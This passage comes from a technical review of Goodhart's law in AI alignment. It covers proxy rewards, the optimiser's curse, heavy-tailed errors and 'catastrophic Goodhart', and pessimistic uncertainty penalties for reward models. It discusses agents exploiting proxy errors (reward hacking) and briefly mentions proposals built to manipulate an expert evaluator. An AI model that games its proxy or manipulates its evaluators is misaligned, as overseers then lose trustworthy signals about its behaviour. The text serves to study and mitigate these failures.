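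Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, there are a million groups, and T is 0.9. Finding a safe outcome in 90% of groups takes at least 8.5 bits per group, or 8.5 million bits. That is only about a megabyte, but a designer who supplies it by choosing between given pairs of outcomes conveys at most one bit per choice, and so must make at least 8.5 million choices.

For realistic tasks, Marklund and colleagues expect the number to be far larger. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid, where an outcome is a record of everything the agent will observe. They suggest that specifying one record might take terabytes and that the designer might need to list millions or billions of records. These figures are illustrative. A terabyte per outcome is plausible only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare, since each additional bit corresponds to roughly halving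 their share.

The most doubtful assumption is that rewards are independent, which means that nothing the agent learns about one outcome applies to any other. But people who dislike one blackout will probably dislike the next. A second theorem therefore groups outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same reward and rewards are independent between cells. The formula stays the same, except that s is now the probability of reaching the easiest cell.

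The paper argues that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same environments. That may be true of small cells. But if a large cell such as "the grid keeps running as it does now" is almost always reachable, s is close to 1 and the multiplier of millions disappears. The theorem would then require only enough bits to identify a safe cell. Feedback is also not the only source of bits, since a language model's pretraining text contains a lot of information about what people value.

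### Goldilocks' Law

If a designer can supply only a few bits of information, the proxy may still be useful to an agent with limited capability. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. The agent exponentially reweights the best uninformed policies, and k is the optimisation pressure.

The theorem is that for any limit in bits, however small, some proxy within it and some level of pressure give an expected true reward above the contemporary value. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

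When k is close to zero, expected true utility changes at a rate equal to the covariance of U and V over the starting distribution. Any proxy with a positive covariance is therefore useful at first. In Gans's example with three outputs, the covariance is positive, so mild optimisation helps. In the railway example, starting from equal probabilities, the covariance is −0.01, so expected true utility falls from the start.

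Like the theorems of Cross and colleagues, this is an existence result. It does not determine the right amount of optimisation pressure for a given proxy or the size of the gain, which could be tiny.

Another suggested remedy is to update the proxy while the agent works, since the theorems assume that the designer fixes it in advance. In the toy case, a designer who knew which of the million groups was within reach would need to supply only 8.5 bits. In practice, the agent would have to ask before doing anything irreversible.

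### Errors of equal size under gradient-based learning

The theorems about unlimited optimisation assume that the agent always finds the action with the highest score. Developers usually train language models with policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows that, with these methods, errors of the same size can have very different effects.

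They analyse a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients. Each output has an adjustable number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. In the simplest case, where outputs share no features, the logit of output y changes at the rate

π(y) × (U(y) − average U),

where π(y) is the output's current probability and the average is over the model's current outputs. An output therefore gains quickly only if it scores above average and is already fairly common.

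Suppose the best output has a score of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a score of 0.8 and a probability of 0.2, and all the others score −1. The average score is −0.62. The mediocre output's logit rises at a rate of 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 and the best output's at 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, so the mediocre output's rises about 17 times as fast despite its lower score. Once the mediocre output has nearly all the probability, the average is close to 0.8 and learning almost stops.

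Here the proxy is perfectly accurate. If it wrongly gave the mediocre output a score of −1, training would move straight towards the best output. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by such an error grows without limit as the initial probability of the best output approaches zero. This result assumes that outputs share no features. If the best and mediocre outputs have similar features, the mediocre one need not be an obstacle. If their features are opposed, the model may never reach the best output.

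| Wrong score | Typical effect on learning |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Misleads: the model may learn to produce the bad output |
| A common bad output scores above average but below the best | Stalls: the model may stay on the bad output for a long time |
| An output other than the best gets a wrong score below the initial average | Little or none |
| An output that the initial model almost never produces gets any wrong score | Little or none |
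| A mediocre output, more common than the best, scores low | Helps: the model reaches the best output sooner |

The fourth row is consistent with the thin-spike theorem, in which a rare error ruins everything, because a rare error can be harmless in a short training run and still determine where unlimited optimisation ends. Shang and colleagues consider training for a limited time T. Their guarantee requires the initial probability of the wrongly scored outputs to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with T. With errors of size 1, feature vectors of length 1 and a permitted change of 1% in the final probabilities, the limit is about one in a million for T = 1 and one in 24 billion for T = 2.

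Shang and colleagues observed the stalling effect when they trained a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. One proxy gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, the half-point proxy could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing proxy could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both proxies usually worked. Exceptions included cases where only the half-point proxy succeeded. An all-or-nothing score gives a model little to learn from if it almost never follows both instructions.

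These differences also make proxies hard to evaluate before training. Developers usually judge a reward model, the learned proxy used in training from human feedback, by how often it ranks a preferred answer above the alternatives. Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models each, using a separate reward model as a stand-in for true utility. Besides this accuracy measure, they tested one that ignores ranking mistakes when the worse answers score below the language model's average. It usually predicted the gain in true utility better than accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on a general benchmark predicted the gain much less well than accuracy on the training prompts.

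## What selection does when errors are random

The theorems about unlimited optimisation allow a proxy's largest error to fall on the worst possible action, which is unlikely if errors are random. Suppose each action's error X is drawn independently from one distribution with mean zero, whatever the action's true utility V. The proxy is then unbiased, and only the regressional form of Goodhart's law remains. The outcome of selecting a high-scoring action depends on how much of its score comes from V and how much from X.

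### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that even unbiased scores overrate the chosen action on average. Let m be the action with the highest score and b the action that is truly best. Then

U(m) − V(m) ≥ U(m) − V(b) ≥ U(b) − V(b).

The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as m, and the second because m scores at least as high as b. The last term is the error on b, which averages zero because the scores don't affect which action is b. The error on the chosen action therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever errors sometimes change which action wins.

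*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) goes through Smith and Winkler's examples. If three actions have the same true utility and the errors are normal, the top score is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average. With ten actions, the figure is 1.54. The effect shrinks when the actions' true utilities differ. If the true utilities of three actions are one standard deviation apart, the average overrating is 0.54, and the agent picks the best action 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction; their original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54.

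Errors shared across actions do less harm than independent errors. Suppose two actions are equally good and each score is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high three times out of four, and the top score is too high by 0.5 on average. If both actions always have the same error, the top score's average error is zero.

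The optimiser's curse is about the gap between the chosen action's score and its result, which is different from regret. When all the actions are equally good, this gap is largest, but regret is zero whichever action is chosen.

### Normal errors

Let V be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let X be normal with mean 0 and variance σ². An action with true utility v gets a score of u only if its error is u − v. Given a score of u, the density of v is therefore proportional to

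exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(u − v)²/(2σ²)).

The exponent is quadratic in v, so this is again a normal distribution, and its mean is where the exponent is highest. Setting the derivative to zero gives v = (u − v)/σ², and hence

E[V given U = u] = u/(1 + σ²).

If σ = 1, an action with a score of 4 has an expected true utility of 2 and an expected error of 2. An action with a score of 8 has an expected true utility of 4. More optimisation still raises expected true utility, but only by half as much as it raises the score.

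The table shows the effect of best-of-n sampling with σ = 1.

| Actions drawn | Expected top score | Expected true utility | Expected true utility with a perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

Selecting with the noisy proxy achieves 71% of the true utility that a perfect proxy would, however many actions the agent draws. That fraction is the correlation between U and V, which is 1/√(1 + σ²). The main effect of the noise is that the agent needs more draws, a little over 40 to match ten with a perfect proxy.

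Dividing every score by 1 + σ² removes the expected disappointment. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustments of this kind and describe them as "disciplined skepticism". Here the adjustment leaves the ranking unchanged, so the agent picks the same action but expects less from it.

Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions the adjustment needs. A partial answer is to estimate them from the scores, as hierarchical Bayesian models do. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that Smith and Winkler's article and a similar one published a year later both use such models. In a simple case, if scores vary across actions with a variance of 2, and repeated scoring of a single action gives a variance of 1, the variance of V must be 1. Estimating how often extreme errors occur takes far more data, and the next example shows why their frequency matters.

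### The same variance with heavier tails

If V stays as before but the error has density 2/(π(1 + x²)²), the error's variance is still 1, so the correlation between proxy and true utility is still 0.71. For large errors, though, the density falls roughly as 1/x⁴, which is a power law, one kind of heavy tail.

| Score | Expected true utility, normal error | Expected true utility, power-law error |
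|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

The power-law proxy is at least as good as the normal one up to a score of about 3, because most of its errors are smaller. Above that, actions with higher scores are worse on average. A Bayesian agent that knew the error distribution would choose an action with a score of 3 over one with a score of 10, so here the adjustment changes the choice.

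For example, an action could score 10 by being worth 5 with an error of 5, or by being worth 0 with an error of 10. With normal errors, the even split is about 72 billion times as likely. With power-law errors, the worthless action is about 18,000 times as likely.

High scores are also much more common with power-law errors. About one action in 4,500 scores above 10, compared with fewer than one in a trillion when errors are normal. An agent that takes the highest-scoring of 4,500 randomly drawn actions gets an expected true utility of about 0.4 with power-law errors and about 2.6 with normal ones.

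### The two selection theorems

Kwa and Thomas (2023) asked what happens in general as selection becomes extreme in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. They model optimisation as drawing an action at random from those that score at least t, and let t rise. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) restate the two results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Both results require V and X to be independent and V to have a finite average.

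Expected true utility grows without limit if:

- V has no upper limit, and
- Pr(X > t + 1)/Pr(X > t) approaches zero as t rises.

The second condition means that each further unit of error is harder to reach than the last. Normally distributed errors satisfy it. With a variance of 1, fewer than 1% of the errors above 4 are also above 5, and the share keeps falling at higher thresholds.

Expected true utility falls back to the average of unselected actions if:

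- X is subexponential, meaning that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a high level about twice as often as a single error does, and
- tᵖ × Pr(V > t)/Pr(X > t) approaches zero for some p above 1, so that V's tail is lighter than X's by more than a factor of t.

Subexponential is slightly stricter than heavy-tailed. Power laws qualify, and so does the log-normal distribution.

**Why light tails help.** Suppose true utility V and error X are both normal with variance 1, and the threshold is 10. An action worth less than 1 passes only if its error exceeds 9, while an action worth more than 2 passes with an error of 8. Errors above 8 are about 5,500 times as common as errors above 9. Before selection, actions worth less than 1 are 37 times as common as actions worth more than 2, but among those that pass, actions worth more than 2 outnumber them by at least 149 to 1. This ratio grows without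 limit as the threshold rises. The same argument works for any level of true utility, so the average true utility of the actions that pass eventually exceeds any given level.

**Why heavy tails do not.** The proof of the other theorem divides the actions that pass a very high threshold t into four groups.

1. Some have an ordinary V and one enormous error. A heavy tail is almost flat over short distances, so a slightly better action has hardly any advantage. With the power-law error above, an action worth 2 is only about 6% more likely to pass a threshold of 100 than one worth 0. The actions in this group are therefore about as good as unselected ones.
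2. Some have a V and an X that are both fairly large. These are rare because, for subexponential errors, a large sum nearly always comes from one extreme term.
3. Some have a V close to t or above it. Each adds roughly t or more to the total, so their contribution to the average is about t × Pr(V > t)/Pr(X > t). This is why V's tail has to be lighter by more than a factor of t.
4. Some have a very negative V. They are rare in the first place, and they need an even larger error to pass.

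As t rises, the first group makes up nearly all of the selected actions and determines the average.

Exponential errors fall between the cases covered by the two theorems, because the ratio Pr(X > t + 1)/Pr(X > t) stays constant. If true utility V is standard normal and the errors are exponential with mean 1, expected true utility levels off at 1 as selection gets stronger.

Strictly speaking, a finite set of actions has a highest score, so its scores have no tail. Kwa and colleagues treat an error distribution as heavy-tailed in practice if it takes sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well. The theorems then describe the trend over the available range of scores.

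### What "catastrophic" means here

Kwa and Thomas call the fall back to the average "catastrophic Goodhart". They mean that the agent loses everything it gained by selecting, whereas in the theorems of Cross and colleagues the agent ends up with the worst outcome.

If errors are independent of true utility V, selection can't make the average V worse than choosing at random. An action with error x passes the threshold t only if V ≥ t − x, and excluding the lowest values of V cannot reduce its average. Since this holds for every x, it holds overall.

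How bad the result is depends on the base distribution. A language model tuned on human ratings would end up no better than the untuned model, despite the resources used in tuning. If random actions are dangerous, as they might be for a very capable robot, falling back to the average could be disastrous.

### Strong, weak and benign regimes

El-Mhamdi and Hoang track the correlation between U and V among the top-scoring fraction α of actions as α shrinks. If the correlation goes to zero, they call this a weak Goodhart's law, and if it becomes negative, a strong one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) also uses a third category from later work, the benign regime, in which optimisation remains useful.

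| Regime | Example | Expected true utility as selection increases |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | V and X both follow power laws, and V has the heavier tail | Keeps rising |
| Weak | V is uniform between 0 and 1, and X is exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Strong | V is uniform between 0 and 1, and X follows a power law | Rises, then falls to the average of unselected actions |

In the weak example, expected true utility can level off at a high value, such as 0.90 out of a possible 1 when the average error is 0.1.

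The negative correlation in the strong regime arises because, when errors follow a power law, actions that need a larger error to pass the threshold tend to exceed it by more when they do pass. Suppose the density of the error falls as 1/x⁵ and the threshold is 3. Actions worth 1 need an error of at least 2, and those that pass score 3.67 on average. Actions worth 0 need an error of at least 3, and those that pass score 4 on average. Among the selected actions, the worse ones therefore tend to have higher scores.

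Optimisation can still raise true utility when the correlation is near zero. When V and X are both normal, the correlation among the top scorers goes to zero, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang class as a very weak Goodhart's law, yet expected true utility grows without limit. The correlation also falls extremely slowly. If the errors have a tenth of the spread of true utility, it stays substantial until the agent keeps fewer than about one action in 5 × 10²¹.

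For heavier tails, the paper suggests a rule of thumb. If the overall correlation is ρ, choosing from less than the top fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of actions can be counter-productive. With a correlation of 0.9, an agent could choose from about the top half of actions, and with 0.99, from the top 14%. To choose safely from the top 1%, it would need a correlation of 0.99995.

These limits are rough. If V is uniform, the error density falls as 1/x⁵ and the correlation is 0.99, a direct calculation puts the peak at about the top 4%, not 14%. In one of the paper's examples, where V also has a power-law tail, the decline begins only at around one action in four million, whereas the rule puts it near one in 256.

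El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated log-normal errors with a uniform V. True utility rose, fell and then rose again to a higher level, though they warn that the computation may be unreliable. If the second rise is real, it cannot last, because this combination meets the conditions for true utility to fall back to the average.

Maier and colleagues apply these regimes to general-purpose AI. They argue that developers cannot write down the true goal and so cannot know the tail of the error distribution. The proxy leaves many aspects of behaviour unconstrained, and the error can grow along any of them. They conclude that the strong regime is a plausible default, that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on optimisation.

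The argument about the breaking point is stronger than the one about the default. An error whose tail is unknown isn't necessarily heavy-tailed, and the theorems behind the regimes cover only particular families of distributions. Developers can also gather some evidence about tails. Kwa and colleagues generated 16,000 responses with Llama 7B-chat and scored them with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors, since a heavy-tailed error would usually show up in the scores. The same reward model gave ambiguous results on 30,000 strings of random tokens. Samples of this size reveal little about errors rarer than one in tens of thousands.

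Experiments have found that heavy optimisation of a reward model reduces true utility. This should not happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent.

### When true utility is heavy-tailed

The problems described so far arise when errors have heavier tails than true utility. But true utility may also be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, since financial returns are heavy-tailed.

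If V's tail is heavier than X's by more than a factor of t, the fall-back theorem applies with V and X swapped. The expected error then returns to its average and almost all of a very high score comes from V, so even a heavy-tailed error can be harmless.

Kwa and Thomas illustrate the case of equally heavy tails with densities proportional to exp(−√|x|) for both true utility V and error X. An action with an extreme score then gets nearly all of it from V or nearly all of it from X, with equal probability. Its expected true utility is half the score, the same as for normal errors with σ = 1, but an action that scores 1,000 is probably worth either close to 1,000 or very little.

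The average true value of the selected actions can keep growing as the threshold rises, even when the error has a somewhat heavier tail than the value. Suppose the true value V has Pr(V > t) = 1/t³ and the error X has Pr(X > t) = 1/t^2.5. At a threshold of 10,000, about 99% of the selected actions are ordinary ones with enormous errors. The other 1% are worth about 15,000 on average, so the average across all selected actions is around 150. An investor who can fund hundreds of such projects might be happy with that, but someone who can choose only once will almost certainly get an ordinary one.

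Kwa and Thomas say nobody knows whether the value of something like an AI safety plan is heavy-tailed. As a precaution, they advise making the evaluator's errors light-tailed. A designer could do this by capping the scores, but a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

Another option is to combine several independent scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that an average is as heavy-tailed as its worst component, and suggest robust statistics instead. With the power-law error from the earlier table, a single score is more than 10 too high about once in 4,800 actions. The average of three scores is that far off about once in 42,000 actions, and the median about once in 7.6 million, because at least two scores must be that far off on the same action. The median's error still has a power-law tail, so the decline still comes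 eventually, but only under much stronger selection. The method works only if the evaluators' errors are independent.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also raise a possibility they call speculative. Suppose a test score U stays within a narrow range while the true utility V includes rare disasters. The error is U − V, so a hugely negative V produces a hugely positive error. The tail of the error then comes from the bad tail of true utility, even if the test is carefully designed. The largest errors fall on the worst actions, and the guarantee that selection does no worse than chance no longer applies.

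## Errors that are larger for some actions than for others

The selection theorems assume that the error X is independent of true utility V, so a worthless action is as likely as an excellent one to be overrated by ten points. A LessWrong review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* calls this implausible. People choose a proxy because it works in a familiar domain, and outside that domain it may be unrelated or negatively related to true utility. Smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy humans, but they would not in a world where lifeless copies of faces far outnumber people. Similarly, an expert's opinion of a research proposal is normally informative, but not if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

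Kwa and Thomas themselves say in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that the assumption fails in real life. They expect complicated or highly optimised plans to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate, so both V and X vary more for such plans. Formal proofs are an exception, because a computer can check even a very ingenious one. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in language models. A reward model learns from a fixed set of answers, but training keeps changing the language model's answers. The reward model's scores therefore become increasingly unreliable on the answers that optimisation produces most often.

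### Unequal spread

Even if every action's error averages zero, the standard deviation of the error may differ from action to action. Suppose true utility is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and an action's error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. By the shrinkage formula, the action's expected true utility is its score divided by 1 + σ². An action with a score of 3 and σ = 2 has an expected true utility of 3/5 = 0.6. An action with a score of 1.5 and σ = 0.5 has an expected true utility of 1.5/1.25 = 1.2, which is twice as high even though its score is half as large.

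Maximising the score favours the actions whose scores are least reliable. Suppose half of all actions are easy to judge, with an error spread of 0.5, and half are hard to judge, with an error spread of 2. The two groups are equally good, but about 9% of the hard-to-judge actions score above 3, compared with 0.4% of the easy ones. Above 5, the hard-to-judge actions outnumber the easy ones by about 3,300 to 1.

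| Score | Share of actions with this score that are hard to judge | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 88% | 0.81 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 1.00 |

Expected true utility hardly changes between scores of 2 and 4. Within each group, a higher score still indicates a better action, but as the score rises, a larger share of the actions are hard to judge. For those actions, each extra point of score adds only 0.2 to expected true utility, compared with 0.8 for easy-to-judge actions.

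If the spread of the error differs between actions, the overall error can be heavy-tailed even when each action's own error is normal. For example, if the spread follows an exponential distribution across actions with mean s, the probability of an error above x falls roughly as exp(−1.5(x/s)^(2/3)), which is slower than exponential. If the spread is also independent of true utility, Kwa and Thomas's fall-back theorem applies, and very strong selection gains nothing. Finding normally distributed errors when scoring one action many times therefore doesn't show that the proxy's errors are light-tailed across actions.

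### Errors that depend on true utility

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two cases. In the light-tailed case, V and X are jointly normal. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of X and c their covariance. For a high threshold t,

E[V given U > t] ≈ t × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

They prove that if a is larger than b, expected true utility grows without limit as the score rises, just as it does with independent errors. The covariance changes only the rate. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, each extra point of score raises expected true utility by 0.8 if the covariance is zero, 0.68 if it is 0.4, and 1.33 if it is −0.4. When the covariance is −0.4, the proxy scores good actions too low, so the true utility of a high-scoring action is usually above its score.

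These figures compare actions with the same score, not agents with the same number of draws. When the covariance is 0.4, an agent that takes the best of n draws gets 98% of what it would get with a perfect proxy. In the other two cases, it gets 89%. Positive covariance exaggerates the differences between good and bad actions, which makes them easier to tell apart.

The condition that a exceeds b matters because it keeps a + c above zero. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, average true utility falls by 0.25 for each point of score, so actions that score 8 have an average true utility of −2, even though both distributions are normal. But this proxy is negatively correlated with true utility on ordinary actions too, so even a modest test would probably reveal the problem.

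In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed case, true utility has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and actions with lower utility tend to have larger errors. In one version, an action with utility v has an error above x with probability exp(−v(x² − 1)), for x of at least 1. The typical error is about 1.4 when v is 1 and about 10 when v is 0.01. Across all actions, the probability of an error above x is 1/x², which is a power law.

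The highest scores therefore go to nearly worthless actions. Expected true utility falls towards zero as 1/t², reaching about 0.0025 at a threshold of 20. With independent errors, selection could never push average true utility below that of unselected actions, but here it pushes the average towards the minimum. The fall is faster when the errors have a lighter tail. If the probability of an error above x is 1/x³, expected true utility falls as 1/t³. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed this dependence to be tractable, so it does not indicate how common such errors are.

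In that example every error is positive, but unbiased errors can also do harm. Suppose half of all actions are worth 1 and have accurate scores. The other half are worth −1, and their scores are equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. The error averages zero at both levels of true utility, yet every action with a score above 1 is worth −1. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to Kwa and Thomas's post, gives a continuous version in which true utility has no lower limit and the size of the error grows quickly as true utility falls, so stronger selection leads to worse and worse actions.

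Making a proxy more accurate can limit how much true utility is gained by optimising it. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives an example in which true utility V is normal with variance 1. The proxy U has normal errors with variance 4 for actions whose true utility is between −1 and 1, and no errors for other actions. If every action had errors with variance 4, the correlation between U and V would be 0.45. Removing the errors on the best and worst actions raises the correlation to 0.52, but expected true utility then doesn't keep growing as optimisation increases.

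| Score | Expected true utility, variance 4 everywhere | Expected true utility, variance 4 only between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.96 |

Suppose the true values of actions have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores are exact for actions worth more than 1, but for the rest they have errors with a standard deviation of 2. An action worth more than 1 can then score 10 only if it is worth 10, which is ten standard deviations above the mean. An action worth 1 can score 10 with an error of 9, which is only four and a half standard deviations. Nearly all high scores therefore come from actions worth 1 or less.

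The limit of expected true utility is 1, not 0 as the comment states. Among the mediocre actions, the density of true utility v at a score of t is proportional to exp(−v²/2 − (t − v)²/8). Expanding the square gives a factor of exp(tv/4), which favours higher v more strongly as t rises, so the distribution concentrates at 1, the top of the allowed range.

The comment's conclusion still holds, since 1 is far below what independent errors would allow. If a proxy's errors are light-tailed but have a larger variance than true utility, optimising the proxy succeeds "for the wrong reasons", because success depends on the proxy overrating excellent actions as much as mediocre ones.

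### Ranking by expected true utility

A Bayesian agent handles unequal errors by ranking actions on their expected true utility, given the score and whatever else it knows about each action. In the example with two groups, it corrects the scores by multiplying those of easy-to-judge actions by 0.8 and those of hard-to-judge actions by 0.2. With 50 actions from each group, choosing the action with the highest raw score gives an expected true utility of about 1.0, and choosing the one with the highest corrected score gives about 2.0. A perfect proxy would give 2.5.

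If the agent's model of V and X is correct, this correction removes the optimiser's curse. The corrected score is the average true utility of all actions about which the agent has the same information. Because the agent chooses using only that information, the chosen action's true utility equals its corrected score on average. No other rule based on the same information achieves higher true utility on average.

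The correction needs a good model of the error, although a rough one may be enough to rank a single pair of actions. For example, the action that scores 3 has an error spread of 2, but the agent will correctly rank it below the action that scores 1.5 as long as it estimates that spread at more than 1.22.

With many actions, small mistakes in the model matter more. Suppose there are 1,000 actions in each group, and the agent mistakes 50 of the hard-to-judge ones for easy ones. With correct labels, it would choose an action worth about 2.9 on average. With these mistakes, it chooses one of the 50 mislabelled actions about nine times in ten, and that action is worth only about 1. The corrected score is also a proxy, and maximising it favours the actions whose reliability the agent overestimates most. If the agent also models its uncertainty about the model, mistakes in that second model cause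 the same problem.

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning beats regressional Goodhart, the kind caused by noise. He wrote that it does not fully beat even that kind. In practice, strong optimisation also tends to find actions unlike any whose true utility has been measured, so the agent has little data about the proxy's error on them and must rely mostly on its prior.

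### Subtracting the uncertainty

A pessimistic agent lowers each score by a penalty that grows with the score's uncertainty. If the penalty is k times the error's spread, the two actions from the first example get 3 − 2k and 1.5 − 0.5k. They tie at k = 1, and the more reliable action scores higher for any larger k. When an unreliable score is below average, the Bayesian correction raises it towards the average, while pessimism lowers it further.

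Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, justify pessimism with a bound on regret. With b the best action and m the top-scoring one, as before,

If V is the true utility, U is the proxy, b is the action that maximises V and m is the action that maximises U, then the true utility lost by choosing m instead of b satisfies V(b) − V(m) ≤ min over a of { [V(b) − V(a)] + [V(a) − U(a)] } + max over a of [U(a) − V(a)]. The first term is small if the proxy does not greatly underestimate at least one near-optimal action. The second is the proxy's largest overestimate of any action. The bound can therefore be small even if the proxy greatly underestimates most actions, but a single large overestimate can make it large.

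The proof splits regret into two terms, V(b) − U(m) and the error on m. The first is no more than V(b) − U(a) for any action a, because m has the highest score. The second is no more than the largest error on any action.

The minimum is small if there is at least one good action that the proxy does not underrate much, however much it underrates the others. The maximum is small only if the proxy does not overrate any action by much, which is far harder to ensure.

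For example, suppose the best action is worth 0.9 and has a score of 0.9, while a bad action is worth 0.1 and has a score of 0.95. The minimum is 0.9 − 0.95 = −0.05 and the maximum is 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. They add up to 0.8, which is the regret of an agent that picks the bad action.

Now suppose the agent has an uncertainty w(a) for each action that is at least as large as the error in either direction, and it subtracts a fraction α of it from the score. The proxy now overrates an action by at most (1 − α)w(a) and underrates it by at most (1 + α)w(a). The bound becomes

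regret ≤ min over a of { V(b) − V(a) + (1 + α)w(a) } + (1 − α) × max over a of w(a).

With α = 1, the last term disappears. The agent then needs only one good action with low uncertainty, however uncertain the rest are. If w is 0.02 for the best action and 0.9 for the bad one, the bound falls from 0.92 with no pessimism to 0.48 with α = 0.5 and 0.04 with α = 1. With α = 1, the scores become 0.88 and 0.05, so the agent picks the best action. This bound never rises with α, but Buckman and colleagues expect the best value to lie between 0 and 1 in general. A fully pessimistic agent has the best worst-case guarantee, but it may pass over good actions because they are uncertain.

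The guarantee also fails if w is too small for an action that the proxy overrates. If the agent put the bad action's uncertainty at only 0.05, that action would score 0.90 after the penalty and the agent would choose it again.

Buckman and colleagues study agents that learn only from recorded data. An agent that takes the data at face value can do badly even with almost unlimited data from a nearly optimal policy, because those data contain little information about other policies. They argue that this is likely in practice because most tasks have a huge number of bad policies and few good ones. The data cover few policies of either kind, so the agent will probably overrate some of the bad ones.

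Many existing algorithms penalise any departure from the recorded behaviour. This is also a form of pessimism, but it estimates uncertainty very crudely, and an agent trained this way may never reach the best policy even with unlimited data.

### Uncertainty penalties for learned rewards

A standard reward model outputs a single number with no indication of how reliable it is. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) estimate the uncertainty with a second network, trained to reproduce the reward model's internal features on a language model's typical answers. This network makes larger mistakes on unusual answers, and they use the size of the mistake as the penalty.

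They tested the method with best-of-n sampling from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and took the correctness of the answer as true utility. They trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test set | Reward model alone | Reward model minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
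| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty made the decline much smaller on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. But on two of the three test sets, accuracy was higher when Yu and colleagues ignored the reward model and chose the answer with the smallest penalty. Much of the benefit may therefore come from choosing typical answers, which would help less on tasks where the best answers are unusual.

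The most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), is to train several models, called an ensemble, and see how much their scores vary. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes. The models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary data, but they often disagreed about the answers that optimisation favoured. On two of the tasks, models that differed in the random seed used for pretraining picked different answers from a set of 16 more than half the time.

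In one study, ensembles of five reward models did better than single models. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds worked better than ones whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble generally worked less well than taking the mean, median, or mean minus the standard deviation.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several of these rules are special cases of one formula. An imaginary adversary may replace the distribution of scores r with a worse one, at a cost of β times the KL divergence between them. The resulting pessimistic score is

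−β log( average of exp(−r/β) ).

When β is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing, so the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, it gives the mean minus a penalty common in practice, the variance divided by 2β.

That penalty can be too large when the scores are not normally distributed. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

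| β | Exact pessimistic score | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

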